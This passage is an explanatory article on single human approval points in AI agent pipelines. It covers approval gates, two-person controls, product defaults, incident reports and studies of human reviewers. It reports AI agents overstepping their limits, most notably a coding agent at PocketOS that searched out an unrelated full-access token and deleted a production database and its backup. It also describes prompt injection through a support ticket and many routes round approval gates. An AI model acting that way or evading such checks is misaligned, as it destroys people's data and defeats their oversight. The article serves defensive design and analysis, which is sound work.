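# Single human approval points in AI agent pipelines, and how to remove them

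## What is a single human approval point?

A single human approval point, or single approval point, is a place in an automated process where one person's decision, or one person's account, is enough for an action to happen. These points matter more as companies adopt AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line, a payment interface or a cloud account. Agents now deploy software, pay out money, change access permissions and handle valuable files, and the usual safeguard is a person who clicks "approve". Removing a single approval point ends that person's sole authority but keeps people in the decision, usually more of them than before.

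### From instruction to execution

Suppose an engineer at an online shop tells an agent that some customers have paid twice for the same order, and asks it to correct the problem. The agent plans to search the payment logs, find the fault in the code, deploy a fix, refund the customers, and send the outside payment processor a file of the affected orders. For each step, the model writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and the values to run it with, such as the refund tool with an account number and an amount. A surrounding program, which developers call the harness, receives each tool call and either runs it or holds it, so the model does not move money directly.

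An approval gate is a step where an action waits until an authorized party allows it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of harness design, describes three common arrangements. The harness can pause before every potentially consequential action, let the agent act and show a person the results before continuing, or interrupt the agent only when a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. For the refunds, reviewing the results comes too late, because the money has already been sent.

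Few designs send every tool call to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk actions, and a human decides the rest. Some systems use an automated reviewer for part of this sorting, which is a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. In the shop, the log searches would go through, a command to erase the payment database would be blocked, and the deployment, refunds and file transfer would wait for a person to decide.

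Products differ in what the person approves. Most of the 15 systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) require approval for each command or call, while a few designs bundle related actions or request one approval for a whole plan. Approving a whole plan saves a lot of clicking, but it means the engineer agrees to "refund the affected customers" before anyone knows which customers the agent will include.

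Under *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide rules on agents, an action at the gate continues if it is approved, ends if it is rejected, and either ends or stays on hold if the request times out. The gate is meant to separate the agent's ability to start an operation from the organization's authority to approve it.

That separation can fail at the last step, execution. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that before agents, the person who approved a merge on the code-hosting site GitHub (the step that adds a change to the shared code) typically also held the session token that authorized it. Now an agent's process may hold the token while the human reads the change elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without approval. The paper proposes giving the token to only one component, which must check the pending action against the recorded approval before it acts.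 This is an approval binding, a technical tie between an approval and the exact action approved, so that a changed action needs a new approval. Without one, the engineer could approve forty refunds and the harness could pay forty-one, and a log would show the extra payment only afterwards.

### Counting the people who suffice

An action has a single human approval point when one person can cause it alone. A better test than who has the approval button is the size of the smallest sufficient group, meaning the fewest people who could together cause the action, counting every route to it.

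Suppose the shop requires two of its three finance managers to approve any refund above $1,000. Going through the gate takes two people, but an administrator acting alone can lower the requirement to one and name herself as an approver, so one person is enough. In general, if the routes to an action need k₁, k₂, …, kₘ people, the smallest sufficient group has min(k₁, k₂, …, kₘ) members. Strengthening one route doesn't change this minimum while a weaker one stays open, so one person would still be enough even if the shop required all three managers.

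The number of people needed to issue a refund can also be zero. This happens when the agent's process holds the refund credential and nothing checks for an approval, or when a gate approves the refund if nobody responds by a deadline.

The count should be of different people, not accounts, because one person with two accounts can fill two places in an approval rule. If ten managers can each approve alone, the number is still one, though a thief has ten accounts to choose from. A right to object does not raise the number if the action goes ahead when nobody reviews it.

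Saltzer and Schroeder used this reasoning in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that set out much of the vocabulary of computer security. They asked whether there was any way that a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer that, one must check whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change the list of who has access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on up.

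Several of the routes found in this exercise do not look like approvals. One is the standing permission, which is access granted in advance so that later actions need no new approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the example of the "always allow" option in the coding agent Claude Code, which collapses many decisions into one. The person who chooses it becomes the sole approver of later actions they have not seen. Standing permissions can also come from habit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to consider automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. Saltzer and Schroeder, by contrast, wanted every access to every object checked, and urged skepticism toward any scheme that gains speed by remembering an earlier check.

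Administrator accounts can also let one person act alone. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, warns in its handbook *Asset Management Operations and Controls* that staff who set up other employees' access can therefore reach and alter records themselves. It asks that someone else promptly review everything they enter. The OCC also notes that in many organizations staff can start a securities transaction either in the bank's own accounting system or through online access to an outside depository. A bank that examined one system at a time could find two-person control in the accounting system and miss that one employee can act alone through the depository.

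Emergency access lets someone skip normal approvals in a crisis, with the action recorded and reviewed afterwards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) provides for such an override when, for instance, human life is under threat. If one person can invoke it, it counts as a route of size one. The record may deter abuse, but reviewers see it only after the action is done.

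### Degrees of reversibility

A single approval point does the most damage when the approved action is irreversible, meaning its effects cannot be undone in time or at acceptable cost. Irreversibility is a matter of degree because the time and cost of undoing an action vary. The shop's request contains three cases.

The new code is the easiest to reverse. If the engineers have kept the previous version, they can redeploy it, often within minutes. But a rollback doesn't undo what the program did while it ran, so if the faulty fix charged another two hundred customers, those charges remain. A refund to the wrong account is harder to reverse. The shop can ask the bank or the recipient to return the money, but its chances depend on how soon someone notices and whether the money is still in the account.

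The copied file is the worst of the three, because even if the payment processor promises to delete it, the shop cannot confirm that no other copy exists. According to NIST, an organization can directly protect information only while it is in the organization's own system, and must otherwise rely on agreements and inspections. Saltzer and Schroeder called control after release "putting strings on information", and found such mechanisms rare and incomplete. They noted that making the copy worthless can limit the loss, as when a commander who knows that the enemy has read a tactical plan draws up another. Changing a leaked password also makes the copy worthless, but there is no equivalent for a customer list or a file holding a trained AI model.

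Designers of agents have to turn this scale into categories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses three. Reading, searching and calculating need no gate; sending email, drafting and modifying files call for a notice and a chance to undo; deleting data, sending money and publishing need explicit approval first. Email's place in the second category is doubtful, because a notice after the email has gone out can't recover a customer list attached to it. The category should therefore depend on the contents as well as the kind of tool. It should also depend on the size of the possible damage, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* treats as a second dimension alongside reversibility. For example, a two-dollar refund may be irreversible but too small to need anyone's attention.

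### What an approval may have to stop

Four quite different things can go wrong when a pipeline relies on human approval, and an approval gate that handles one of them may be useless against another.

1. An honest agent error. The agent misreads the logs and lists customers who paid only once.
2. An agent misled by text it reads. An outsider has written into a support ticket that refunds should go to a different account, and the agent takes this for part of its task. Security researchers call the technique prompt injection.
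3. A careless approver. The refund list is visibly wrong, and the manager approves it without reading.
4. A stolen or abused approver account. A thief has the manager's login, or the manager is the thief.

An attentive approver with accurate information can do a lot to stop an agent's error or a planted instruction, but accurate information is hard to provide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the gate display the agent's reasoning. This helps with ordinary mistakes, but an agent misled by a planted instruction may well give a sincere and plausible reason for following it. For a payment, it is safer to check the account number and amount taken directly from the tool call.

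The approval step itself is partly responsible for careless approvals. Too many prompts cause what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls approval fatigue, in which users click "approve" by reflex. The problem also occurs without AI. The OCC's *Internal Control* (2001) reminded bank examiners that people have to carry out most controls, and that even well-trained staff with the best intentions become distracted, tired or confused. Training and clearer screens do nothing against a stolen account, because the person using it wants the bad action to go through.

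Software engineering and finance offer three remedies. Quorum approval (k-of-n) requires at least k of n named people to approve an action. It is mainly meant to guard against the careless approver and the stolen account, since one lapse or one theft is no longer enough to get an action approved. Another person also checks the agent's work for mistakes, though this helps less if the approvers overlook the same things. Separation of duties bars anyone from holding two conflicting roles, such as proposing and approving the same action. It is meant to prevent abuse, so a thief with the engineer's account could instruct the agent but could not approve what it proposes. A cooling-off delay is a fixed wait between approval and effect during which someone can cancel the action. It could help with all four failures if someone checks the action and finds the problem before the wait ends.

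The test above shows how agents complicate separation of duties. When one employee prepares a payment and another approves it, the smallest sufficient group is two. If an agent prepares the payment on the instructions of the person who then approves it, the record still lists two names, but only one is a person's, so the smallest sufficient group is one.

### Origins

None of these remedies was invented for AI. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, including "separation of privilege", which holds that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. They credited the observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham, who had made it in 1973. Different programs, organizations or individuals can each hold one key, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can expose the protected information. Agent pipelines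 face all three risks: an agent's error is an accident, a planted instruction is a deception, and a manager who abuses an account commits a breach of trust. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. They also imagined a user who wants a file to change only if two people agree, which amounts to a 2-of-n quorum. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

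Their glossary has a word for something close to an approval gate, though the word did not catch on. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney published a paper comparing military and commercial data security policies. Their model made separation of duty part of integrity policy, which aims to keep records correct rather than secret. The paper led computer scientists and auditors to hold a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

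Banks use both ideas but distinguish between them. Under dual control, two people must act together to access something. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* gives the example of one employee having the key to the vault cash and another having the combination. Segregation of duties, the banking term for separation of duties, divides a transaction into parts, so that the person who makes an entry does not also reconcile the account. US regulation requires dual control for some assets. According to the OCC, a national bank must place the assets in its fiduciary accounts (those it manages for others) under the joint custody or control of at least two officers or employees designated by the board for that purpose. For other transactions, the requirement can depend on size. The OCC gives the example of requiring two signatures above a specified limit.

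Both ideas appear as controls in NIST SP 800-53. AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires an organization to choose certain privileged commands or other actions and have two authorized people approve each one before it runs. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and says organizations should weigh the risk of requiring a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response. AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organization to write down which duties must lie with different people, then set access rights to match. This is meant to keep one malicious person from succeeding without an accomplice. Under AC-5, people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions, and because a violation can span several systems, organizations should consider all of them together. NIST also lists dual authorization for changes to a system and for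 two actions that are very hard to reverse, deleting backups and wiping storage media.

The catalog's access rules already cover "processes acting on behalf of users", which is broad enough to include an AI agent. It is less settled how AC-3(2) and AC-5 should work when an agent proposes the action. NIST has a project to adapt the catalog to AI, called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI). When NIST updated the project page on October 20, 2026, it listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases, but the only overlay text available was an annotated outline for predictive AI.

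## Where can one person authorize an irreversible action today?

One person can authorize many of the irreversible actions that companies now hand to AI agents, and several widely used products require no approval until an administrator sets up a rule. Examples appear in the documentation of GitHub, which hosts and deploys code; Stripe, which processes payments; Microsoft Entra, which controls who holds administrator roles; and Microsoft Intune, which manages a company's laptops and phones.

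### Deploying code

A code change on GitHub can go through two gates before it reaches customers. The first is at the main branch, the shared version of the code. Changes usually enter this branch through a pull request, in which someone proposes a change and others review it. The second gate is at the environment where the code will run, such as production, the live system that customers use.

Neither gate requires a reviewer by default. GitHub's *About protected branches* says that a new branch protection rule only stops people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. An administrator can then require a chosen number of approving reviews, either from people with write access to the repository or from the designated owners of the affected code. If the code has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, according to GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule*.

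GitHub can also bind an approval to the changes reviewed, but again only as an option. When enabled, this setting records the pull request's changes at approval and cancels the approval if a later edit alters them. Without it, an agent could get approval for ten lines of code, add a hundred more and merge them all. GitHub calls this a "hijacked" pull request and considers canceling old approvals the safer choice. A milder option requires approval from someone other than the last person to push code. If that is off too, a reviewer can add code to a colleague's pull request and then approve the result.

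Anyone with write permission, including a connected program, can set the result of a required automated test, so an agent with that permission could mark its own tests as passed. An administrator can prevent this by naming the one app whose results count. Anyone with write permission can also dismiss a reviewer's request for changes if the reviewer is unavailable, unless the company has restricted who may do so.

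A company can list up to six reviewers for a deployment environment, but only one of them has to approve, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. Each entry on the list can be a whole team, so with six teams of ten, any of sixty people could release a deployment alone. Reviewers need only read access to the code. The person who started the deployment can also approve it, unless an administrator has blocked self-review.

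On the Free, Pro and Team plans, GitHub offers required reviewers only for public repositories, so a company on one of these plans would have to move to the Enterprise plan to set up this gate for private code. Other companies may set up a gate that requires no human approval, because outside services such as Datadog and ServiceNow can supply automated approvals through a feature still in public preview.

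Administrators can pass both gates by default. Branch rules don't apply to them unless the company turns off that exemption. For deployments, GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a "Start all waiting jobs" button. An administrator presses it, picks the environments, types a comment and confirms, and the jobs run without a reviewer. A company can turn off this override too. Whoever lets a job run, whether a reviewer or an administrator, also gives it access to every secret stored in the environment, such as database passwords.

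Companies can exempt software too. GitHub's *Allow bypassing required pull requests* (2021) announced a way to list people and teams who may skip pull requests, and suggested using it for an automated process that changes the code directly. In 2021 such a process would usually have been a script that did the same thing every time. An AI agent that takes over the script's account inherits the exemption, but its changes are much harder to predict.

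### Moving money

According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, an administrator chooses which actions need two-party approval and who may give it, and can add conditions such as a minimum amount. One designated reviewer then approves or denies each request. Nobody can approve their own request, and requests expire after 14 days.

These rules are optional for staff, but Stripe sets some up in advance for agents if the company has tagged the agent's API key, the secret code a program sends to prove it may use the account. By default, an agent with a tagged key needs a reviewer's approval to issue refunds, cancel subscriptions, send payments or transfers, make payouts or convert currency. Stripe's *API keys* also includes changes to the account's configuration among the defaults, but the list in the approvals guide does not.

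Stripe lets a company require a second person's approval when an agent sends an outbound payment, but doesn't offer the same rule for payments sent by employees. A thief with an employee's login may therefore face one fewer check than the company's own agent.

The default rules don't apply if the company forgets the tag. They also don't cover an agent that holds the account's ordinary secret key, and Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person, agent or system with that key can do anything in the account. A single administrator can also delete the refund rule, issue the refund and put the rule back, leaving only an entry in the security log. Stripe lets companies prevent this by requiring approval for rule changes, and they can also require approval for invitations to new administrators.

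Stripe also lets a business with a single user turn on two-party approval, but only for its agents, because it treats an agent's key as a separate actor from the administrator. One person's approval is therefore still enough to authorize an agent's action.

An approved payment goes through automatically, so nobody can cancel it after the reviewer presses "Approve". The company then has to get the money back from whoever received it.

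### Granting access

One person can often give an agent power over an account in one step, by completing a consent screen or connection form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises customers who connect Claude to Stripe to use a restricted, read-only key rather than the account's full secret key. The key belongs to the agent, not to any person, and lets Claude answer billing questions in every channel the connection covers. Whoever completes the form grants a standing permission. With the full key, that permission would give the agent control over the company's payments.

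An administrator can withdraw the agent's permission immediately by expiring its Stripe key, but this doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done. If the administrator replaces the key instead, the old one can keep working for up to seven days so that programs have time to switch.

Administrator roles carry more risk, because some of their holders can give access to others. In Microsoft Entra, a company can make staff eligible for a role, which they then activate when they need it, for at most 24 hours at a time. The company chooses whether activation requires approval. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers, but the first to respond decides for everyone, so the second is only a backup. Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise for administrators, warns that they cannot require approval from two users.

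Entra doesn't let people approve their own activation, and a request lapses if nobody approves it within 24 hours. According to Microsoft, service principals, which are accounts for programs rather than people, can't approve requests either, so an agent that runs under one can't act as an approver.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) requires approval to activate Global Administrator, Entra's most powerful role. Its security baseline, reproduced in Tenable's *MS.AAD.7.6v1*, says that approval makes it harder for an attacker with stolen credentials to take over. However, an active Global Administrator can change the approval settings alone, and can also assign a role permanently, which removes the need for activation.

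Intune can erase a company's devices remotely. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains how a company can require a second administrator to approve a wipe, a new script or a role change. No administrator, including a Global Administrator, can approve their own request. After approval, the requester must return and press "Complete" before the action starts, and a request expires after three days without progress. Intune doesn't notify approvers, so a requester with an urgent request has to contact one directly.

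This protection is off by default. Once it is on, creating a policy takes two accounts, but deleting a policy may take only one. Microsoft warns that a company can lock itself out by protecting role changes too early. For recovery, Microsoft tells an administrator to delete the policy and doesn't mention a second approver. A company that relies on the feature should test whether one account can delete a policy.

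The table gives the default for each action. It also covers copying out a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Each developer sets its own rules for this.

| Action | Who can approve | Approvals needed by default | Can requesters approve their own? | Who can change the rule | How long an undo remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code (GitHub protected branch) | People with write permission, or code owners | None; an administrator sets the number | A reviewer who pushed the last change can, unless a setting forbids it | Repository administrators and people with a rule-editing role | While the old version survives; side effects may remain |
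| Deploying code (GitHub environment) | Anyone on a list of up to six people or teams | None; one if the company lists reviewers | Yes, unless a setting forbids it | Environment administrators | While the old version survives; side effects may remain |
| Refund by an employee (Stripe) | A designated reviewer | None; one if a rule exists | No | Account administrators | Until approval; then only by recovering the money |
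| Refund or payout by an agent with a tagged key (Stripe) | A designated reviewer | One | The agent can't, but the person directing it may be able to | Account administrators | Until approval; then only by recovering the money |
| Connecting an agent to an account | Whoever can create the key | None beyond that person's own decision | Yes | Whoever manages the keys | Access ends when the key expires; past actions remain |
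| Activating an administrator role (Entra) | A named approver, or senior administrators if the company names none | None; one if the company turns approval on | No | Global and Privileged Role Administrators | Administrators can remove the role at any time; past actions remain |
| Wiping a device (Intune) | A member of the approver group | None; one if a policy exists | No | Intune Administrators and people with a policy-managing role | None, except from a backup |
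| Copying out model weights | Depends on the developer | No common default | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | None once a copy is outside the developer's control |

### From ticket to production

Default settings combine in ways that are hard to see when each product is examined separately. Suppose the online shop with the duplicate charges requires two approvals for its main branch, lists three engineers as reviewers for production, and blocks self-review. It leaves every other GitHub setting at its default.

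Ana, an engineer, assigns the ticket to an agent that has its own GitHub account. The agent writes a fix and opens a pull request, which Ana and her colleague Ben approve. The agent merges the change, which starts the deployment, and Ana approves that too. The block on self-review doesn't stop her, because the agent's account started the deployment. The record contains three approvals from only two people.

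Even Ana and Ben may not have seen the code that reaches customers. Approvals stay valid by default when the code changes, so the agent could have added to the fix after they read it. Ana could still notice the addition at the deployment gate if she opened the code again.

The shop also has to count the other routes to production:

1. **Intended route.** Ana and Ben supply all three approvals between them. This takes two people.
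2. **Administrator override.** An administrator pushes code straight to the main branch and presses "Start all waiting jobs". This takes one person.
3. **Rule change.** An administrator lowers the required approvals to zero, removes the production reviewers and lets the change through. This takes one person.
4. **Exempt account.** The shop once let its release script skip pull requests, and the agent now runs under the script's account. Nobody reviews the merge, and one engineer approves the deployment. This takes one person.
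5. **Inherited credentials.** The agent runs on an administrator's laptop and uses her login. If the harness doesn't stop it, the agent can do everything in the second route without asking anyone. This takes no one.

The smallest sufficient group is therefore min(2, 1, 1, 1, 0) = 0.

To raise that number, the shop should start with the inherited credentials. If the agent can use only its own account, which can write code but not administer the repository, the minimum rises to one. Removing the script's account from the exemption list and binding administrators to the rules closes two more routes. The rule change remains open because administrators who have to follow the rules can still edit them.

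Putting the administrator role behind another system's approval may only move the problem to that system. If the shop used Entra, a Global Administrator could change Entra's approval settings alone. This is the regress in Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara example. Stripe and Intune let companies stop it by requiring the same approval for changes to the approval rules. On a product without that feature, the shop could copy the bank's arrangement for vault cash. One person would keep the administrator's password and another the physical security key needed to sign in, so neither could edit the rules alone.

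### Two outages at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. The *Financial Times* and Amazon gave different explanations.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes a 13-hour interruption at AWS, citing a newspaper report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes would normally require. Several employees also described an outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, and a senior employee called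 the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that a user error, specifically a misconfigured role, caused the event, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event was brief and affected one service in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers contacted it about the event. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default requests authorization before it acts. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

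These accounts conflict over the second event and over how much the AI was to blame, but they largely agree about access. An engineer had broader permissions than intended, and according to the newspaper, the agent inherited them, as in the shop's fifth route. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand, but a narrower role or a second approver might have stopped either the person or the agent. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has made clear whether anyone saw the deletion command before it ran.

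Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access. How much this helps depends on whether the peer reviews each command or only the request for access. A colleague who approves an engineer's access for the day may never see a command that deletes something.

The next dispute concerned Amazon's retail website, where an outage on March 5, 2026 kept shoppers from checking out for several hours. Rooprai reported for Reuters that user reports on the tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000. Amazon attributed the problem to a software code deployment. Internal documents gave a figure of 6.3 million lost orders, according to NDTV's account of reporting by *Business Insider*. According to the documents, the outage came from a production change that someone was able to deploy without going through the company's formal documentation and approval process.

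Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before changing code on these systems, record the change in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called the measures "controlled friction".

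AI's role in this is harder to establish. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

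The internal documents described by NDTV link Amazon's Q assistant to an outage on March 2, which led to about 120,000 lost orders, but not to the much larger outage on March 5. The March 5 outage is therefore better evidence about missing approvals than about AI.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the *Financial Times* claim that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed this, saying it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Its denial is compatible with the 90-day reset, because the two-reviewer rule for certain systems applies to all code, not just AI-assisted code.

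### The Stryker and PocketOS deletions

The attack on the medical technology company Stryker on March 11, 2026 shows what someone can do with one administrator account, though no AI agent took part. Handala, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, wiped the company's devices with Microsoft Intune's built-in command and needed no malicious software of its own. The HIPAA Journal's *CISA Advises U.S. Organizations to Harden Microsoft Intune* (2026) relays a report, based on one unnamed source, that the attackers took over an administrator account, used it to create a new Global Administrator account, and sent the wipe commands from that new account.

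The group claimed to have wiped 200,000 devices and erased 12 petabytes of data, but attackers have a reason to exaggerate. CISA's alert about the attack gives no device count.

CISA (2026) recommended that companies give each administrator role only the permissions its daily work requires, use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and turn on Intune's second-administrator approval for wipes and other high-impact actions. With that approval turned on, the thief would have needed a second account to carry out the wipe. But requiring a second account gives little protection if one stolen account can create another and make it an approver, so appointing approvers should also require two people.

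On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and its backup at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Nobody had to approve the deletion. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on a post by the founder, Jeremy Crane, and an interview with him.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential problem, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token gave full access to Railway's API, including the power to delete volumes. The volume had the same name in staging and production, and the agent deleted the production one. Crane watched all this happen in nine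 seconds. Thirty hours later he was still working to restore service, and his customers had lost reservation records.

Crane says the company had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. Those rules were instructions to the model, and nothing at Railway enforced them. According to Crane, Railway had no confirmation step, and the token was not limited to one environment. The closest thing to human approval was someone's earlier decision to create a token with that much power and leave it in a file.

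A second approver on the team's pull requests would not have prevented the deletion, because it never went through a pull request. A gate at Railway would have stopped the command whichever token the agent found. A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent's credentials can't reach it, and the command that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its backup.

### The missing failure rate

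These incidents prove that an agent or a single account can cause serious damage, but they don't show how often this happens. Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of comparable actions, and incident reports cover only the failures.

Amazon's outages show why the number of changes matters as well as the number of incidents. Treadwell told staff that a trend of incidents had emerged since the third quarter of 2025, but NDTV also notes that AI has let Amazon's engineers ship more code. If incidents doubled while changes tripled, each change would have become a third less likely to cause an outage, even though the website failed more often. Amazon has said it saw no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish the counts outsiders would need to check this.

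Incident reports also leave out the cases where approval worked. When a reviewer rejects a deletion command, customers don't notice and journalists have nothing to report. The four cases became public because a website went down, employees talked to reporters, attackers boasted or a founder wrote a post. Comparing one approver with two would also require ordinary records, including how many requests reviewers saw, how many they refused, and how many approved actions someone later had to reverse.

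## How well does one person review an agent's requests?

One person reviewing an agent's requests misses many of the dangerous ones. In the largest recent experiment, paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. In two smaller, independent experiments, people who had to decide on every request stopped between 45% and 76% of the actions they should have refused, and the rate depended heavily on what the prompt showed them. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite human inattention as a reason to hand routine approvals to an automated reviewer.

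### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but did not know what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

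The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The remaining counts follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
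| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both checks missed 110 commands, and overlaps of this kind limit what anyone can gain by combining two imperfect checks.

Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may be because testers who approve everything without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner and so are overrepresented late in sessions.

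With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. A larger concern is that Anthropic sells the reviewer that won, and published the result to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the study, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that constant prompts wear people down and that auto mode is the better option. But he noted that it missed 11% of dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

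The testers were not working on their own code. Someone who knows that a test environment is disposable loses nothing by approving a command that erases it, while an engineer with a live customer database would probably review the command more carefully. But people also tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so it is hard to say whether the setup made the testers more or less careful than they would be in real work.

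The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The published results don't include how many safe commands the testers or auto mode refused in this experiment.

A prompt to approve a command also differs from a request to move money. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports of agents damaging files, found 31 cases in which the prompt showed a command but not its effects. It gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. A refund request can at least show the amount and the customer's name, so a finance manager is more likely to notice that $4,000 should have been $400. But a wrong account number looks much like a right one. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many bad payments a manager would catch.

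### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic. Users could approve 97% of prompts without being careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer has a higher approval rate than Claude Code's users, approving about 99% of the requests it checks.

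The figure for rejected plans shows that the same users will read and refuse when they have an opinion about the question. It doesn't prove that people are good at spotting danger, since a developer may turn down a plan simply because she prefers another way to build the feature.

The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence of the prompts' value. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off. Among command-line users, 43% have written a rule that lets any program in a language such as Python run without a prompt, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Of the 290 file-damage reports, 80 involved actions that users had set to run automatically, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

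This weakens the advice quoted earlier from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* to consider automatically approving whatever users always approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm (such as deleting rows from a production database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

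Users chose their own mode, so the comparison is not randomized. Developers who work on riskier systems may prefer manual approval, and their sessions would then do more damage under any reviewer. The flagging can also distort the rates. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 did serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. To rule out both problems, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

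### Independent experiments

The problem is older than AI agents. Between 2010 and 2013, security researchers found that people accepted consent dialogs out of habit, that few phone users understood the permissions apps asked for, and that the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested people who supervise agents.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 such actions (40.3%). Of these participants, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport. They were stricter about money,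 but 35% still approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had asked for, and 32% approved a $25 lounge pass. No real money was at stake, and an accounts department would treat larger sums differently.

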